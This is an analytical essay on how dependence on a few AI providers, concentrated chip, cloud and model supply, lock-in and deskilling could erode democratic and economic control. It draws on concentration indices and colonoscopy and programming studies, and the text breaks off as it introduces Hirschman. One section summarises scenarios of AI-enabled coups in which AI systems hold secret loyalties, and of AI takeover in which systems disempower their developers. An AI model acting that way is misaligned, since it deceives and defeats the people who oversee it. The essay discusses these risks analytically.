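# How growing dependence on a few AI providers could weaken democratic and economic control

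## What does it mean to depend on an AI provider?

An AI provider is a company that trains artificial intelligence models or sells access to them, including cloud companies that host other companies' models. Banks use these models to monitor payments, software firms to write code, and government offices to process paperwork. Few of these users could build the models themselves, and most rent them from a small number of companies, the leading ones based in the United States and China. Some researchers worry that this reliance, built up one purchase at a time without anyone seizing power, could leave citizens, businesses and elected governments with less say over their own affairs. Judging that worry requires knowing what these users buy, when buying becomes dependence, and what "having a say" means.

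### What is for sale, and who sells it

The AI supply chain begins with chips. Frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time, run on specialised processors. The American firm Nvidia designs the leading ones, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC needs lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. A few Korean and American firms make the fast memory used with these processors. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, stresses that one stage cannot substitute for another, so a shortage of memory holds up everything even when processors are plentiful.

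Most organisations that use such chips rent time on them from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which own data centres full of them.

Many customers skip this step too and rent a finished model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The customer's software sends a request over the internet, and the model runs on machines that the provider owns or rents and returns an answer. The customer never holds a copy of the model. Developers of open-weight models, by contrast, publish the trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model, so that others can run it on their own machines if those are powerful enough. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the size of one such model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 2.8 trillion parameters, which is far too large for an office computer.

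The newest product is the agent, a model with tools and permission to act. It opens files, runs programs, sends messages and works through multi-step tasks with little supervision, so buying an agent is closer to buying labour than to buying software.

These layers fail differently. Chips that a buyer already owns keep working after the seller stops shipping, but a buyer who uses a model over the internet can lose access the same day. The layers also depend on one another, so a firm that has signed with two model companies for safety may find that both rent from the same cloud provider. Some buyers also don't know what AI they use. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, a paper about British finance, observes that AI often arrives inside a purchased product, or through a project team, and is never recorded in the register of things the firm relies on.

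### When use becomes dependence

Two questions separate use from dependence. What does the buyer lose if the supply stops? And how long would it take to replace?

Two offices can rent the same model but depend on it to different degrees. A museum might use it to translate letters from foreign lenders. If the provider closes the account on Monday, the museum signs up with another service, the letters go out on Wednesday, and nobody outside notices. A benefits office might use the model to read each claim, check it against pay records and draft a decision for an official to approve. When the office bought the system, it had two hundred clerks who could do this by hand. Five years later it has twenty, the paper forms are gone, and legislators have made the rules more complicated because the software could handle them. If this office loses access to the model, people miss their rent. Signing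 up with another provider does not help much until somebody has connected the new model to the records, tested it against the law and trained the staff.

An organization that uses AI depends on its provider only if losing the service would do significant harm and the organization could not soon replace it. A bank may rely heavily on AI for customer service, but it has little to fear from any one provider if its assistant can switch to a second model within an hour. Nor does a design team depend on the provider of an image generator if it would lose nothing important without the tool, even if no substitute exists.

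A buyer's fallback is what it can still do, and how well, if the supply stops. Shelby sorts a firm's AI systems by how critical they are and by what could take their place. A system is substitutable if another model would do, degradable if the firm could go back to people or simpler software and give a worse but tolerable service, and irreducible if losing the AI means losing the service. In one of his examples, a firm replaces a fixed set of rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model. The firm has a fallback if it keeps the old rules in working order but not if it scraps them, even though the new model is the same in both cases.

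Shelby also gives the example of a customer-service assistant backed by a staffed contact centre. The firm may be tempted to shrink the contact centre, since every month without an outage makes the staff look idle. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" once the manual process behind it has decayed, even if the firm's records still list it. A firm can therefore become more dependent without buying anything new. His cases are stylised and he did not survey firms, so they show how an organisation gets into this position but not how many already have.

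Buyers can easily overestimate their ability to leave an AI provider. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on AI and sovereignty, treats a list of alternative vendors or a contractual right to terminate as weak evidence that a buyer could leave. Better evidence would be a tested migration, a funded continuity plan, and staff who still know how to do the work.

An AI service can also fail while it keeps running. When the provider updates the model, or incoming claims start to differ from the ones it handled well, more answers can be wrong even though they still arrive on time and in the right format. Shelby considers this silent degradation the most important way AI systems fail. For the benefits office, it could be worse than an outage because nobody switches to the fallback.

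### Democratic control and economic independence

Democratic control means that citizens, mostly through courts and the people they elect, can make public decisions, inspect them and reverse them. In the benefits office, Parliament still sets the rules on who gets money, but inspection is harder. A claimant's lawyer who asks why the office refused a claim may find that part of the answer lies in a model whose workings the provider treats as a trade secret. Reversal may be hardest, because a minister who loses faith in the system has the legal power to turn it off but would then have no way to pay anyone the following week.

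Tran illustrates this distinction with two hypothetical hospitals. One has an oversight committee that can suspend an AI system but no safe way to run the service without it. The other could easily change supplier, but nobody there has a duty to consider a well-founded complaint. The second case seems a reason for caution in blaming providers, because the hospital created the problem itself and changing supplier would not fix it.

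A firm or country is economically independent if it can refuse a supplier's terms and survive, even if refusing hurts it. For example, if an AI provider doubled its price or banned a use that the customer cares about, an independent customer could reject the new terms.

A country can be independent in this sense without being self-sufficient. Marciniak describes digital sovereignty as a practical capacity to keep essential services running, protect data, audit systems, change suppliers and negotiate acceptable conditions. By that standard, a country with three foreign suppliers and a working fallback is better off than one with a single domestic supplier it cannot leave. Tran adds that a domestic provider is not necessarily easier to leave than a foreign one. Governments use the label "sovereign AI" for infrastructure or models they claim to control, but the label alone does not show that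 a country has these capacities or that its citizens have democratic control. A state could be economically independent, owning every chip and model it uses, and still have poor democratic control because no citizen can inspect the decisions it makes with them.

Both are matters of degree, and neither was complete before AI. Ministries have long bought payroll systems and legal advice from outside. So the worry has to be about how much AI changes the degree of each.

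### Who might end up with the control

If a public office or a firm loses control over its decisions, there are three places the control might go.

An AI provider sets the price, decides which uses to permit and chooses when to retire a model that customers have built on. Marciniak calls this "private governance", meaning contractual and technical decisions that are private in legal form but set working conditions that other people can hardly negotiate.

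Depending on an AI provider also means depending on the government with legal authority over it, which may want different things from the provider. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two groups of its most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. Customers lost access even though they had no dispute with Anthropic, which had no power to keep serving them. China could restrict its own companies' models in the same way.

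The last candidate is the AI systems themselves. If an official has four hundred drafts to approve in a morning and approves them without time to review them properly, the model is in effect making the decisions, even if it doesn't want anything and nobody chose to hand them over. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) considers a more serious case, in which the thresholds for escalating a conflict might exist only in a vendor's instructions to its model or in safety layers that the vendor manages. The paper concedes that ending commercial dependence altogether may be unrealistic, and aims to keep it from growing into what it calls "decision capture".

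The three kinds of dependence are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Switching from one American provider to another gives some protection against the first provider but none against the US government. Running an open-weight model on one's own machines helps with both, at least until the machines need replacing, but it doesn't help the official with four hundred drafts.

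### Gradual loss, coups and takeovers

Most writing about AI and the loss of control has been about faster threats than growing dependence on a provider. *AI-enabled coups*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, considers how a small group might use AI to seize a state, and names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. It lists three conditions that would help them: an AI workforce loyal to particular leaders, secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access to the relevant capabilities. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that loyalty matters because even dictators need supporters to run the state and put down revolts, and those supporters can desert, while obedient machines would not.

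In an AI takeover, by contrast, the systems themselves pursue goals that conflict with human interests and disempower the people trying to control them, including their developers.

Dependence can arise without anyone planning it and without an AI system turning against people. The textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides AI risks into misuse by people, misalignment of the systems, and systemic risks, which come from the way AI fits into society without any one actor intending the result. Among the systemic risks, it distinguishes sudden collapses from harms that accumulate, and our concern with the benefits office is the accumulating kind. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes the most far-reaching claim of this sort, that people could permanently lose their influence through small advances in AI, without any coordinated grab for power.

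Forethought's scenario requires AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, whereas the benefits office could become dependent on a mediocre model. But a slow process leaves people time to object. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people slowly lose power. It seems fair to expect any argument from dependence to explain why people who can see what is happening, and who still have votes and budgets, would fail to stop it.

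### The ordinary case for relying on suppliers

Nearly everyone depends on suppliers for nearly everything, and is richer for it. A hospital, for example, buys its electricity and scanners from specialists. This lets it concentrate on patients, and the specialists get better at their jobs by serving many hospitals.

The argument for relying on a large provider is unusually strong when the first copy of a product is expensive and further copies are cheap. Suppose a model costs a billion dollars to train. Split among ten million users, that is $100 each. A country that trains its own model for a hundred thousand officials pays $10,000 per official, not counting the cost of running it. It must soon pay again, because the cost of staying at the leading edge grows by a factor of two to three and a half every year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Marciniak, a critic of concentration, grants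 that large firms can provide reliable services and make sophisticated tools widely available, and cites experiments in which generative AI raised workers' performance. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a state cut off from advanced models to lose productivity relative to its competitors and to become less able to defend itself against computer attacks.

A seller's own dependence on others can also restrain it. American chip designers and cloud companies need Asian factories, and those factories need foreign equipment and materials, so each can hurt the others but has a reason not to. Providers also need customers. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the leading AI companies as commercially fragile, borrowing far more than they earn. Such a company would be rash to scare its customers by cutting some of them off arbitrarily.

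How strong this restraint is depends on which side would lose more if the relationship ended. Marciniak calls an unequal relationship of this kind "asymmetric interdependence". The benefits office is a clear example, because it would lose its ability to pay claims, while the provider would lose only one of thousands of accounts. Still, reliance is normal and mostly beneficial, and maintaining alternatives costs money that could go to patients or claimants. Anyone who argues that AI is a special case therefore needs to explain how relying on it differs from other kinds of reliance.

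### The claims to test

The argument that dependence on an AI provider is special rests on four claims. First, a few companies, in very few countries, control the supply of AI. Second, buyers who have come to rely on it find it hard to go back. Third, their dependence gives the provider, or the government behind it, leverage, which is the ability to obtain concessions because the other side would lose more if the relationship ended. Fourth, this leverage shapes public decisions as well as prices.

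Each claim could fail while the others hold. If there are many good suppliers, a buyer who dislikes one supplier's terms can choose another. If going back is easy, the number of suppliers hardly matters. If a break would hurt the provider as much as the customer, neither can dictate to the other. If the provider only ever uses its position to charge more, the problem is one for competition authorities and has little to do with democracy. The case of the official with four hundred drafts is different, because that office can lose control without anyone using leverage. For that to happen, the office only has to rely on AI and find it hard to go back.

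## How concentrated is the supply of AI, and how much already rests on it?

The first of the four claims is that a few companies, in very few countries, control the supply of AI. Counting suppliers is a poor test of this claim, because one supplier may have most of the customers and the rest almost none.

### The concentration index

Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or concentration index for short. They square each supplier's percentage share of the market and add up the results. Suppose four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market. The squares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, so the index is 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred firms with 1 percent each score 100. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the firm with 40 percent of this market accounts for more than half of the 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number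 of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration, which is about 3.3 in this example.

*Guideline 1* of the US Department of Justice's 2023 merger guidelines classes a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. A market of five equal firms scores 2,000, and one of six scores 1,667. If a merger adds more than 100 points and leaves the market above 1,800, the authorities presume that it harms competition unless the companies can show otherwise. The threshold was 2,500 from 2010 to 2023. It is a working rule for judging mergers, and crossing it has no particular immediate effect on customers.

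### From models down to minerals

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored the layers of AI supply on this single index, using figures available in July 2026. The data include usage shares from an online platform for models, market research on clouds and chips, and US government statistics on minerals. Akimitsu grades each figure by how directly it was observed, from official counts to rough proxies. Where a source groups small suppliers together, Akimitsu includes their combined share in the market total but does not square it, so the true index can only be higher.

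| Step in the supply chain | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms together) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms together) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |
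| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

Packaging joins processors and memory into a working AI chip, and lithography machines print the finest circuits. Akimitsu gives no concentration index for AI processors, but one firm supplies about 86 percent of them, and that share alone would add nearly 7,400 points to the index. Factories in Taiwan make 92 percent of the most advanced logic chips.

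Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises upstream, from the finished product towards the raw inputs. The pattern is clear from models to lithography, but minerals are harder to compare because their index counts countries instead of firms. Models are also concentrated when counted by country. Akimitsu's index for the nationality of frontier-model developers reaches 5,539 in 2026, though it covers only the 23 models released by July. Over the whole of 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 frontier models and American ones 68, which gives an index a little over 4,000. The three largest cloud companies are all American, so clouds would score at least 3,969 on the same basis. A government worried about foreign states rather than companies therefore faces high concentration along the whole supply chain.

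A chokepoint's effect on its users depends partly on its share of their costs. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ percent. Gallium, a metal recovered as a by-product of making aluminium, is a negligible part of a chip's cost. If it were a thousandth of the cost, doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by about 0.1 percent. But a chipmaker that cannot get gallium cannot make the chip. Akimitsu therefore identifies lost supply as the threat. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply.

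Little of this mineral concentration comes from geology. China has 32 percent of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93 percent of the graphite, and it has about 1 percent of the cobalt reserves but refines 79 percent of the cobalt. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared. Other countries could rebuild this capacity, but Akimitsu expects mines and refineries to take years, and investors hesitate to finance a plant that an established rival can undercut.

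Electricity is also a constraint, though no single firm dominates its supply. A new American power plant now waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008. This presumably favours cloud companies that already have connected data centres over would-be competitors.

The steps with the highest scores are also the furthest removed from the benefits office. A halt in gallium shipments would affect the office only later, when capacity runs short or prices rise. Trouble at the model company or the cloud provider could cut off its service at once. The scores for those two layers therefore matter most to an ordinary user, but they are also the least reliable in the table.

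The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers reach many companies' models through one connection. Its users have chosen a setup that makes switching easy, and the data leave out ministries with long contracts and employees who use the assistant built into their office software. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter that month, which may be typical of cost-conscious developers but is unlikely to be typical of Western governments. Akimitsu warns that the figure is a snapshot of one platform. A second measure gives a firm-level index of only about 490, but it is based on the number of frontier models each developer has released, so a model with a handful of users counts as much as one with hundreds of millions.

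The concentration score for cloud computing depends on how the market is defined. In *Big techs' AI empire*, Gambacorta and Shreeti look at the rental of basic computing infrastructure, which they consider the segment most relevant to AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold nearly 75 percent of it. If three firms hold 75 percent of a market, the score is at least 1,875, even when their shares are equal, so the cloud layer is highly concentrated on this definition. Akimitsu uses a broader definition, which gives a lower score, and acknowledges that this understates concentration.

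### How much rests on this supply

Most of the evidence on how far the world relies on AI is about how many people use it. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites figures showing that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. Forecasters expected OpenAI to take in over $13 billion in 2025. Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, write that generative AI is spreading much faster than earlier technologies of comparable importance.

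These figures measure adoption, not dependence. A weekly user may be a student who could write the essay alone or a clerk who no longer has paper forms to fall back on. The totals do not separate households from firms and public bodies, or show what a hospital or tax office uses AI for and how many of them could carry on without it. Measuring dependence would require asking organisations how long they could keep essential services running if they were cut off, and checking whether they had ever tested this.

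Spending is a poor guide to dependence, for the same reason that the price of gallium is. The benefits office might pay its provider less than it pays for heating and still be unable to pay anyone's rent without the model, while a firm may spend millions on AI tools that its staff would hardly miss. A count of nine hundred million users shows that a failure at one company would inconvenience a great many people, but not how many organisations no longer have a fallback.

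### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Even if many companies sell models today, the number could shrink. In a natural monopoly, one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two, so competitors tend to merge or fail. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the market for the most capable models to tend toward natural monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, see monopoly or oligopoly in several layers of the industry.

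The argument that AI favors large companies rests partly on cost and partly on data. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and the company with the most customers can spread such a cost over the most users. A popular model also collects more data from its users, which may improve it and attract still more users. Gambacorta and Shreeti describe a "cloud-model-data loop" in which a company's own cloud helps it build better models, and the data from those models helps it build the next ones.

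Goldstein and Salib reject both parts. They argue that the cost of training matters only relative to the size of the market. They compare a training cost of perhaps $1 billion with running costs of around $5 billion and revenue of more than $10 billion, and conclude that there is room for several firms. These numbers are rough, and the leading companies still lose money, which Goldstein and Salib attribute mainly to investment in research and growth. The cost argument seems to me the weaker part of their case, because a company that must repeat that investment every year to stay at the front has a large fixed cost, even if the spending is classed as investment.

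Goldstein and Salib's argument about followers is stronger. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $125 million in two years. Performance also rises slowly with computing power, so a developer who spends far less than the leader ends up only somewhat behind. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which was well ahead of GPT-4, for just over $5 million. That sum excludes earlier research, but Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure does too, and that others can now repeat the method.

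According to Goldstein and Salib, developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, Meta and the team behind Qwen, consistently match the best model of six months earlier. If so, a leading company can charge a monopoly price only for capabilities that open-weight models don't yet have. This helps a benefits office, because a six-month-old model can read claims well enough. But six months could be too long for a bank to wait if its attackers already have the newest model.

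It is less clear that followers could keep up without leaders to follow. The AI Now Institute, an advocacy organisation critical of large technology companies, reported in 2025 that DeepSeek was widely believed to have trained its model partly on the output of OpenAI's. If followers save money this way, a leader that found a way to prevent it could widen the gap. Open-weight models are also free to copy, but large ones such as Kimi K3 are still expensive to run.

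Goldstein and Salib argue that the data feedback loop is now much weaker. Developers now improve models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems with answers that a computer can check, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. This requires good problems and good simulated environments, which a large customer base does not supply. They acknowledge that user data could become important again if models have to learn practical trades by watching people at work. Companies are already starting to use agents in offices, where the agents see how people do their jobs, so I would not treat this question as settled.

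The record so far supports Goldstein and Salib. In 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the invention behind today's language models, and it looked like the obvious future monopolist. Two newcomers, OpenAI and Anthropic, then overtook it. In the two or three years before Goldstein and Salib wrote, these three companies and xAI each had a plausible claim to the best model at some point. Prices also fell. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one) for its o3 model, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. The saving per job is smaller if GPT-5 needs more tokens, but it would have to use eight times as many input tokens to cancel the cut in their price.

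All this is evidence against market power, the ability to overcharge because customers have nowhere else to go, but it is less informative about dependence. Goldstein and Salib sketch a possible 2045 in which four AI companies do about 6 percent of the world's economic work and compete so fiercely that they keep 1 percent of their revenue as profit, yet are "immensely powerful." Customers in that world get excellent prices, but they may have no staff left who can do the work, and changing provider helps them only if the switching costs, including disruption, are manageable.

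### Rival models on the same machines

Goldstein and Salib confine their argument to models. They agree that the markets for chips and cloud computing look much more concentrated, but note that Google's own processors already compete with Nvidia's and that AMD and Intel are trying to enter. They also concede that a company with market power elsewhere in the supply chain could capture the gains from cheap models.

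The AI Now Institute thinks that cloud companies are in this position. If computing power stays scarce, they profit from controlling it. If models become more efficient, each answer costs less to deliver and people ask for more of them. Either way, the cloud companies profit while the model companies compete with one another. Some cloud companies are also partners of the firms they host. Microsoft gave OpenAI cheap computing power in return for large spending commitments and, as of 2025, 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* raises the possibility of foreclosure, in which a technology giant limits rival developers' access to essential cloud computing or data. Goldstein and Salib answer that neither Microsoft nor any other large investor controls these companies outright, and that Microsoft and OpenAI quarrel as often as they cooperate.

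Competition among models protects a firm whose provider raises prices, retires a model or bans a use, because another company will want its business. It does not protect against failures that the rivals share, such as an outage at a cloud that hosts them both. Marciniak adds that rival models may also share a chip supplier or distribution platform. Even a hospital that keeps two models on separate clouds probably relies on chips that TSMC packaged, though that would matter only when the machines need replacing.

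Few people dispute that supply is concentrated in AI chipmaking, where one or a few firms control memory, packaging and lithography, and in the refining of several minerals, which one country controls. Cloud computing is less clear, but I lean towards counting it as concentrated because AI developers rent from a narrower market than cloud customers as a whole. People disagree most about models. Buyers today can choose among several good ones, most of them American or Chinese. Whether they will still have that choice in ten years depends largely on how cheaply trailing developers can keep catching up.

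## How does reliance that begins as a choice become hard to reverse?

A buyer with several good models to choose from may still be unable to do without AI. Going back to human work can become much harder even while changing provider stays easy.

### Leaving one provider for another

An office usually starts with a small use of AI, such as drafting letters, that it could drop the next day. Then it connects the model to its records so that staff don't have to copy details into it. Programmers write software that expects answers in a certain format, managers rewrite procedures around the new steps, and auditors learn which mistakes the model tends to make. Each change saves work at the time, but whoever replaces the model later has to redo many of these changes and test the results.

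An office that switches AI providers may lose some of what it has built up. It can usually export its documents, but its agent also depends on standing instructions, permissions, links to other programs and sometimes a stored memory of earlier work, and the new provider may have no equivalent for some of these. Even instructions copied word for word can produce different behaviour in a different model, so an office that spent a year correcting how its agent handles unusual claims may have to repeat part of that work.

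An office can also rely on a model it never bought. In *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, Goodwin and Salem (2026) observe that other vendors build Anthropic's Claude into products that US agencies already use. They add that software written with Claude's coding tool can't easily be told apart from software written by people, and that checking every borrowed component would be practically impossible. Code written with a model is less worrying than a live connection to one, because finished code keeps running if the model disappears, but it becomes a problem when it needs repair and nobody on the staff understands it.

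All this raises the switching cost, which is the money, time and lost quality involved in changing suppliers. The result can be lock-in, where an office stays with a provider it would not choose if it were starting afresh. Suppose a rival would charge the office $500,000 a year less, but moving would cost $3 million. Over five years the office would save only $2.5 million in fees, so it does better to stay.

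Lock-in can be a fair bargain, because customers may be compensated for it in advance. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) explain that switching costs give sellers lucrative power over existing customers, so sellers compete hard for new ones with introductory offers and price wars. This early competition can adequately replace later competition. The argument works best when the same person gets the discount and pays the later price, but in government one minister may get the discount and leave a successor to pay the higher price. Farrell and Klemperer also think that firms probably make their products incompatible too often, and they favour policies that promote compatibility.

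Models are unusually easy to swap for simple uses, such as the museum's translations. Most accept and return text through similar interfaces, and routing services such as OpenRouter help users switch between them. Replacing an agent takes longer, but a firm can prepare by keeping its instructions and test cases in its own files and regularly running some of its work on a second model.

However, a second model doesn't help an office that has to work without AI. This could happen if a court ruled that automated decisions on claims were unlawful, or if a government restricted all the providers based in its country at once. Easy switching between models may even make the office more dependent on AI as a whole, though less dependent on any one provider, because a manager with a backup model has less reason to keep the clerks.

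### Going back to human work

When experienced staff leave, the office loses knowledge that it cannot easily write down. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026), a paper about software organisations, describes much of an organisation's knowledge as tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot fully put it into words. For example, a caseworker may sense that a landlord's letter is forged without being able to state a rule for spotting forgeries, so a manual won't preserve that ability.

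Training posts can disappear too. The simple cases that a model takes over first are often the ones beginners learn on. Without those cases, trainees have little useful work to do, so the office stops hiring them. This saves salaries immediately, and the shortage appears only years later, when experienced staff retire and there is nobody to replace them.

An invented example shows how these losses affect recovery. An office of 1,000 caseworkers decides the same number of cases every year, and every case takes the same amount of time. The office automates 10 percent of cases in the first year and raises the share steadily to 80 percent in the fifth, cutting staff to match. Then it loses access to its AI and has no other model to use. New caseworkers need six months of training. An experienced caseworker can train two of them at a time but decides no cases while teaching, and the office never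 assigns more than half its staff to teach.

| Supply stops in | Trained staff left | Work they can do by hand | Time to rebuild the staff | Backlog by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 900 | 90% | 6 months | about 4 weeks of work |
| Year three | 550 | 55% | 6 months | about 4 months of work |
| Year five | 200 | 20% | 18 months | 12 months of work |

In year one, 50 caseworkers teach 100 newcomers while the other 850 keep deciding cases. In year five, half of the 200 caseworkers have to teach. The office has 400 trained staff after six months, 800 after a year and 1,000 after eighteen months. Its output over the three half-years is 10, 20 and 70 percent of normal, which leaves a full year's worth of cases undecided. This backlog is about thirteen times as large as in year one, although automation has grown only eightfold.

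The time needed to rebuild rises in steps. Each six-month round of training can at most double the staff, so one round is enough as long as 500 people remain. A manager who checked in year three would find that rebuilding still took six months, as it did in year one, and might conclude that cutting staff was safe.

These results depend on the assumptions. If training took a year, rebuilding from 200 staff would take three years. Former staff might return, which would help most in the first year, when they have only just left. If the office had kept 400 caseworkers instead of 200, it could rebuild in a year with a backlog of about six and a half months. But it would have to pay 200 people it doesn't need in a normal year, and a finance department would want to know how likely a stoppage is.

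### Do people lose the skill?

A study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, suggests that the remaining caseworkers might be less skilled than the example assumes. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they used AI on some days, and on the other days they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

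The fall in doctors' unaided detection rate remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other conditions had also changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, below their unaided rate a few months earlier. The patients or the workload may therefore have changed, and not only the doctors' skill.

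A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 percent afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. The less experienced doctors did no worse afterwards either. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any effect on them might wear off once they stop using it. If so, a hospital could recover from this kind of skill loss fairly quickly. But the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

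People who have never learned a skill have nothing to recover. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from an Anthropic research programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need to check a model's work. The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time.

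Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who let it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 percent. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the second group may have scored higher because they were more curious. Shen and Tamkin acknowledge that they measured learning over about an hour, whereas professional skills form over months or years.

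Other experiments have found both gains and losses in skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes an experiment with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without it by 0.27 standard deviations. In other trials it describes, with 1,222 people, assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. AI can evidently help people learn as well as replace their practice, and employers have some influence over which happens.

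Neither the Polish study nor Shen and Tamkin's experiment measured what happens to an institution. A hospital whose doctors lose skills can retrain them or have a colleague review their work, but the invented office could lose most of its capacity even if every remaining caseworker kept all their skills. To measure this, researchers would need to switch off the AI in whole offices for several weeks and record how many cases the staff could decide, and how well.

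### Sensible decisions with a result nobody chose

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how individually sensible choices can add up to a poor outcome. It models technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property called increasing returns. In a simple example with two technologies, half the buyers value A's features 10 points above B's, and the other half value B's 10 points above A's. Each sale makes a technology one point better for later buyers. If A happens to get 11 sales ahead, every later buyer chooses A, including those who prefer B's features.

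In Arthur's model, the winning technology need not be the better one, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version, stresses that the overall result can be inefficient even if every buyer's choice is perfectly rational.

This has not described competition among the leading AI companies well so far, because they have overtaken one another too often. It may better describe competition between AI and human work. As more offices automate, AI tools improve and more people learn to run them. Meanwhile, colleges close their courses for caseworkers, software firms stop maintaining the older systems, and an office in trouble can no longer borrow staff from its neighbour.

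No single office bears the full cost of losing these alternatives, because all the offices share them. Suppose 20 offices can each save $5 million a year by automating, but each one that does so weakens the shared alternatives, which costs every office, itself included, $400,000 a year. Each office automates because its $5 million saving exceeds the $400,000 it loses from its own decision. Once all 20 have automated, each saves $5 million a year but loses $8 million. They would all be better off if none had automated, but an office that held back alone would give up the $5 million saving and avoid only $400,000 of the loss.

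This is a collective action problem only if the shared loss is large enough. If each office's decision cost every office $200,000 instead, each would lose $4 million in total and still come out ahead, so automating would be the right choice for all. Nobody appears to have measured the real figure, which depends on how often supplies fail for everyone at once and how badly people suffer when they do.

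Critics of Arthur set a stricter test for lock-in. In a discussion of his work on the legal reference site FindLaw, the term applies only when a better alternative exists, people know about it, and switching would cost little. By that standard the caseworker office isn't locked in, because rebuilding its staff would be very expensive. The office may be right to keep using AI in year five, but it has lost a choice that it could have kept cheaply in year one.

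An office might not have known in year one that the choice was worth keeping. Gogoll describes the Collingridge dilemma: people cannot reliably predict a technology's effects until it is widely used, and by then changing it costs too much. If one ministry funds all 20 offices, though, it can take their shared loss into account and pay some of them to keep trained staff. Competing firms have no shared funder to do this, and a firm that paid for idle staff while its rivals did not would have to charge higher prices or accept lower profits.

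## How does dependence turn into power over the dependent party?

When an office loses its fallback, its position changes even if the provider treats it exactly as before. Albert Hirschman, an economist who had fled Nazi Germany, explained why in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He was writing about trade between countries, especially Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours in the 1930s, but most of his reasoning also applies to firms and public bodies.

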